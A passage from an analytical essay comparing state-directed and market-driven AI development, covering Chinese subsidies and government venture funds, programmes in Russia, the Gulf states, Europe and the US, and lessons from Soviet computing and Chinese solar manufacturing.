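Private laboratories did get public help. Local governments pay companies to develop and register models. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan for large foundation models. Several cities hand out vouchers for computing time, and language model developers can apply for compute subsidies, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The state also pays half the electricity bill of some of the largest data centres if they use only Chinese chips, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg article from April 2026. That condition helps Huawei and other domestic chip makers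 but disadvantages developers who would prefer Nvidia's chips.

These rewards can matter to a small company. Qian notes that the startup MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computers to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's maximum reward, though that figure covered only one stage of training and no salaries. The rewards are trivial for the leading laboratories. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 totalled more than three thousand times Hangzhou's largest prize.

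The rewards also repeat a mistake of Soviet planning. Many local governments cite the number of models that local companies have filed as evidence of innovation, and they pay companies for each filing. A company can then earn money from a model that nobody needs, much as a Soviet factory met its plan by producing processors without disks. The damage is smaller than in the Soviet case because the payments are only a small part of the industry's income and customers can ignore a bad model.

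The companies' staff also had experience at American firms, whereas Soviet computer designers could not work for a company like IBM and then start their own. Of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, 16 had worked for Microsoft, most of them at the research laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998, according to *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells business data.

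### Measuring the effect of Chinese public money

Two groups of economists led by Martin Beraja have studied what the Chinese state contributes when it works through companies. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines the state as a buyer. Chinese police forces hire companies to recognise faces in video from street cameras. The companies also get access to the video, which they can use to train their software.

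A police contract could help or hurt a company's commercial work. The company can reuse the data and trained algorithms in a product for shops, but engineers who write software for the police have less time for other customers. To find out which effect was larger, the economists looked only at companies that had won police contracts and compared the change in their commercial software after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one.

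The economists called a contract data-rich if the police force's prefecture had more high-resolution cameras than the median. Comparing data-rich contracts with the others removes the effects they share, such as the income and prestige of working for the police. They counted each company's new products in official software registrations and used a neural network to sort commercial products from government ones.

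Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-scarce ones. They also released more government software, so the police work did not crowd out commercial products. The two groups had released software at similar rates before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the police simply chose faster-growing companies in the places with many cameras.

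The result is good evidence that a state can speed up innovation by buying from companies when it has something they cannot get elsewhere. It applies poorly to language models, whose developers train mostly on internet text and data from their own users. The study also counts products without measuring their quality.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied the funds that Chinese national and local governments use to buy shares in young companies, as private venture capitalists do. They found 1,863 such funds, with $912 billion between them by mid-2023. Most of the money went first to other funds, so they traced it through up to four layers of ownership to 45,419 companies. About 23 per cent of the amount reached AI companies, which would be roughly $210 billion. That figure depends on a very loose definition of an AI company, since the official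 business register counts 1.4 million of them in China.

Government funds spread their investments more widely across the country than private funds, which cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds also chose weaker companies, judged by how many major software products each had released before the investment. But these companies then increased their software output faster than companies with private backing.

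Stanford SCCEI's summary *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* covers 9,623 AI companies that had received investment. Of these, 4,115 had both government and private money, and the government invested first in 71 per cent of those cases. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the company directly. The economists conclude that the government's choice gave private investors information, either about the company's quality or about whether officials would support it.

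These comparisons are weaker than the one with police contracts because they have no equivalent of the camera numbers to separate the effect of the money from the effect of which companies received it. Growth rates also make small companies' gains look larger. A company that goes from two products to four doubles its output, while one that goes from twenty to thirty grows by only half, despite adding five times as many products. Private investors might follow the state because they expect officials to protect the companies it owns, which would be a mild form of the soft budget constraint. The Stanford SCCEI summary calls it "unclear" whether the gains justify the spending.

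### Russia, the Gulf states and Europe

Russia's main AI developers are Sber, a bank in which the state holds just over half the shares, and Yandex, an internet company whose Dutch parent sold it to Russian investors in 2024 at a steep discount that Moscow required. Both have millions of customers in Russia and face limited foreign competition there. Sber has trained large models, including one with about 700 billion parameters in 2025. Yandex started training one of its 2025 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Neither company has come near the frontier, but the state's influence is not the only reason. Sanctions have kept them from buying Nvidia's chips legally since 2022, and many Russian engineers left the country that year.

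The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but few AI engineers of their own. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute recruited abroad, rented American computers and in 2023 released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. Newer models soon overtook it. In 2025 another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, released K2 Think, a reasoning model also built on Qwen. Developers in Shanghai, Moscow and Abu Dhabi have therefore built on Alibaba's published models.

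The United Arab Emirates has since put more emphasis on hosting other companies' AI. G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company, is developing a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts for American companies, including OpenAI. That would power about 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, nearly twice the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a similar company, Humain, in May 2025. Both countries depend on American export licences for their chips. The Soviet Union instead accepted worse machines to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

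European governments have mostly paid for shared computers and research. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, on a national supercomputer. None of these projects both aims to build a frontier model and has close to enough money to do so. Europe's strongest developer is Mistral, a private French company.

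### The United States

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in government facilities, with companies as contractors. A similar AI programme could have made the US government the owner of a frontier AI laboratory.

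The US government has not built one. Its largest AI research programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes the plan to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in a single system.

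The Genesis Mission relies heavily on companies. In October 2026 eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The programme's main call for research teams offered $293 million in federal money, about an eighth of what the companies pledged. This comparison exaggerates the companies' share, because credits cost less to provide than their stated value. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations in the first 278 awards.

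By October the Department of Energy had selected 297 projects, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that twelve of them had just won larger second-phase awards totalling $159 million, or about $13 million each. That amount is useful to a research group but far too little to train a frontier model. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting other research funds to it were wrong. Soviet weapons programmes did displace other work, so it is fair to ask whether this programme does too.

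The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, is a task force with no laboratory of its own. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy and consulting companies, consumers and religious groups.

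Trump has also talked of "partnerships" in which the government would share the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, notes in *AI Brought to You by the Feds* that Congress would at least have to create a sovereign wealth fund and choose an agency to hold the shares. Such a stake would move the United States towards picking champions, because a government that earned money from OpenAI would have a reason to favour it over competitors and regulate it leniently.

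### How much of a market each programme has

A market ecosystem combines competing suppliers, customers who can switch between them, private finance, staff who can change employers and the closure of failed firms. The entries below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Programme | Competing suppliers | Customers who can leave | Private finance | Mobile staff | Failures close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
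| Soviet computing | Rival institutes, no rival sellers | No | No | Very little | No |
| Chinese private laboratories | Many | Yes | Yes, with state funds | Yes | Mostly |
| Chinese state institutes | Several | Few paying customers | Little | Yes, often to companies | Rarely |
| Sber and Yandex | Two main ones | Yes, with few alternatives | Some | Many emigrated | Unlikely |
| Gulf programmes | Few at home | Yes, mainly foreign tenants | Some, from foreign partners | Yes, mostly recruits from abroad | Unlikely |
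| European public programmes | Many applicants for grants | Few customers yet | Little | Yes | Projects end with their grants |
| Genesis Mission | Many | Yes, scientists can change tools | Yes, from suppliers | Yes | Projects can lose funding |

The Chinese private laboratories have the fullest set, and they have come closest to the frontier. This fits the Soviet lesson but does not prove that the market made the difference. These laboratories also had far more chips and engineers than the Russian or European programmes, and some of their customers chose them partly because American services are unavailable in China.

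The table also shows that every present programme is very different from the Soviet one. Even Russia's AI developers can download foreign models, read foreign research and lose customers to competitors.

### A project or an industry

Soviet planning worked best on projects with one goal and one customer, and it worked badly in an industry with thousands of buyers. Frontier AI has features of both that kind of project and that kind of industry.

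The first argument for treating frontier AI as a project is that a developer trains a model at a handful of sites, with a very large investment and a few hundred key researchers. Benchmarks also show within days whether a model is better than its predecessor, much as a test flight showed whether a missile worked. CSIS argues on these grounds that national totals of chips matter less than whether China can gather enough of them for one laboratory to match the Americans. It estimated that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, yet it thought China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000, as large as the biggest American ones then in use. It expects gathering chips in this way to fail by about 2030 if one frontier model then needs millions of them.

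China has tried to adapt its bureaucracy to such an effort. According to CSIS, the science ministry took over work from fifteen other bodies in 2018 and was overwhelmed by administrative work. The Communist Party then created a small, powerful science commission in 2023 under the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang. A computer scientist on China's top political advisory body, quoted by MERICS, wanted to go further and set up teams like those that built China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. He complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had scattered computing power.

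Over a longer period, frontier AI looks more like an industry than a missile programme. A missile could stay in service for decades, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each released several successive models in 2025 alone, so a laboratory that reached its goal would have to start again within months. Developers also learn from paying customers, who find faults that benchmarks miss and whose fees help fund the next model. And they depend on suppliers of chips, memory, power equipment and software, which are improving their own products for many buyers.

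Merging laboratories would also reduce the number of independent attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories each have a 15 per cent chance of finding the next important method in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. A merged laboratory with all their chips could run just as many experiments, but the same few managers would choose them all. If those managers backed the wrong idea, no other laboratory would be left to show that they were wrong.

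That risk is smaller for a follower, as it was for the Soviet rocket engineers who had the V-2 to guide them. A Chinese state project reproducing a method already proved in America would have the same advantage, and it could succeed while remaining several months behind. It would lose that advantage if it tried to take the lead. The argument is stronger for chip-making, because China's effort to build an EUV machine has a single goal and a working foreign example. That makes it a more promising task for state direction than designing the next AI model. Running hundreds of such machines profitably afterwards would again be a job for an industry.

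### When AI does much of the research

As AI systems take over more of the research, a laboratory looks more like a project, in that adding chips speeds it up more. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, a government that doubles a laboratory's chips without adding human researchers speeds up its progress by only about 37 per cent. If AI systems supply all the labour and their number grows in step with the chips, doubling the chips also doubles the labour, and the rate of progress doubles.

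Shifting research from people to AI models favours state programmes, because a government can move chips by decree far more easily than it can recruit good researchers. The shift also reduces two old handicaps. A secret laboratory suffers less from isolation if most of its researchers are copies of a model, which doesn't need to attend conferences, and it depends less on talented people who might prefer to work elsewhere.

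But the quality of the AI systems doing the research also matters. In the same model, a laboratory whose AI systems were half as productive as its rival's would progress at about 68 per cent of the rival's rate with equal chips, and would need nearly 50 per cent more chips to keep up. A state laboratory that began behind would therefore start with weaker AI researchers, and the developers of the best models might refuse to sell to it or keep their strongest models to themselves. Automated research also does nothing to spread AI through offices and factories, where Soviet computing had its worst failures.

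### Solar panels, batteries and the case for state direction

China's solar and battery makers, which now dominate their world markets, are the strongest evidence that state direction can work in a modern industry. Both industries began behind foreign competitors. Chinese officials made them priorities, and local governments and state banks gave their companies cheap land and credit. For several years until 2019, car buyers could get the main subsidy for electric vehicles only if the battery came from an approved list, which left out the leading Korean suppliers. CSIS says that China came to dominate electric cars without mastering the petrol engine, and it expects Chinese planners to look for a similar way around the most advanced chip-making machines.

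This record shows that states can build an industry that sells to millions of customers. Its success is hard to credit to free markets, since private investors alone would probably not have built so many factories so early.

But Chinese officials did not run the solar companies' laboratories or choose their customers. They supported many rivals, and some of the best-known failed. Suntech, which the city of Wuxi had helped to finance, became the world's largest maker of solar panels, but its main subsidiary was insolvent by 2013. Foreign buyers could reject poor products, and German solar subsidies created much of the early demand for Chinese panels. CATL, the largest battery maker, was a private company whose founders had learned the trade at a Japanese-owned firm. Levin and colleagues similarly attribute advanced innovation to open collaboration and competition among public, private and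 academic organisations.

In AI, this method looks like what Chinese local governments and investment funds already do, and quite unlike a single national laboratory. The method can be wasteful. Rival provinces built far more solar factories than the world could use, and several of the largest manufacturers lost billions of yuan in 2024. Qian sees a similar risk of waste in AI, where local governments that are short of money bid against one another for companies. Solar panels are also fairly standard products that become cheaper as factories grow, whereas a new AI model can make an older one obsolete within a year. Subsidies like those that expanded solar production might only help an AI company keep running a model its customers have abandoned.
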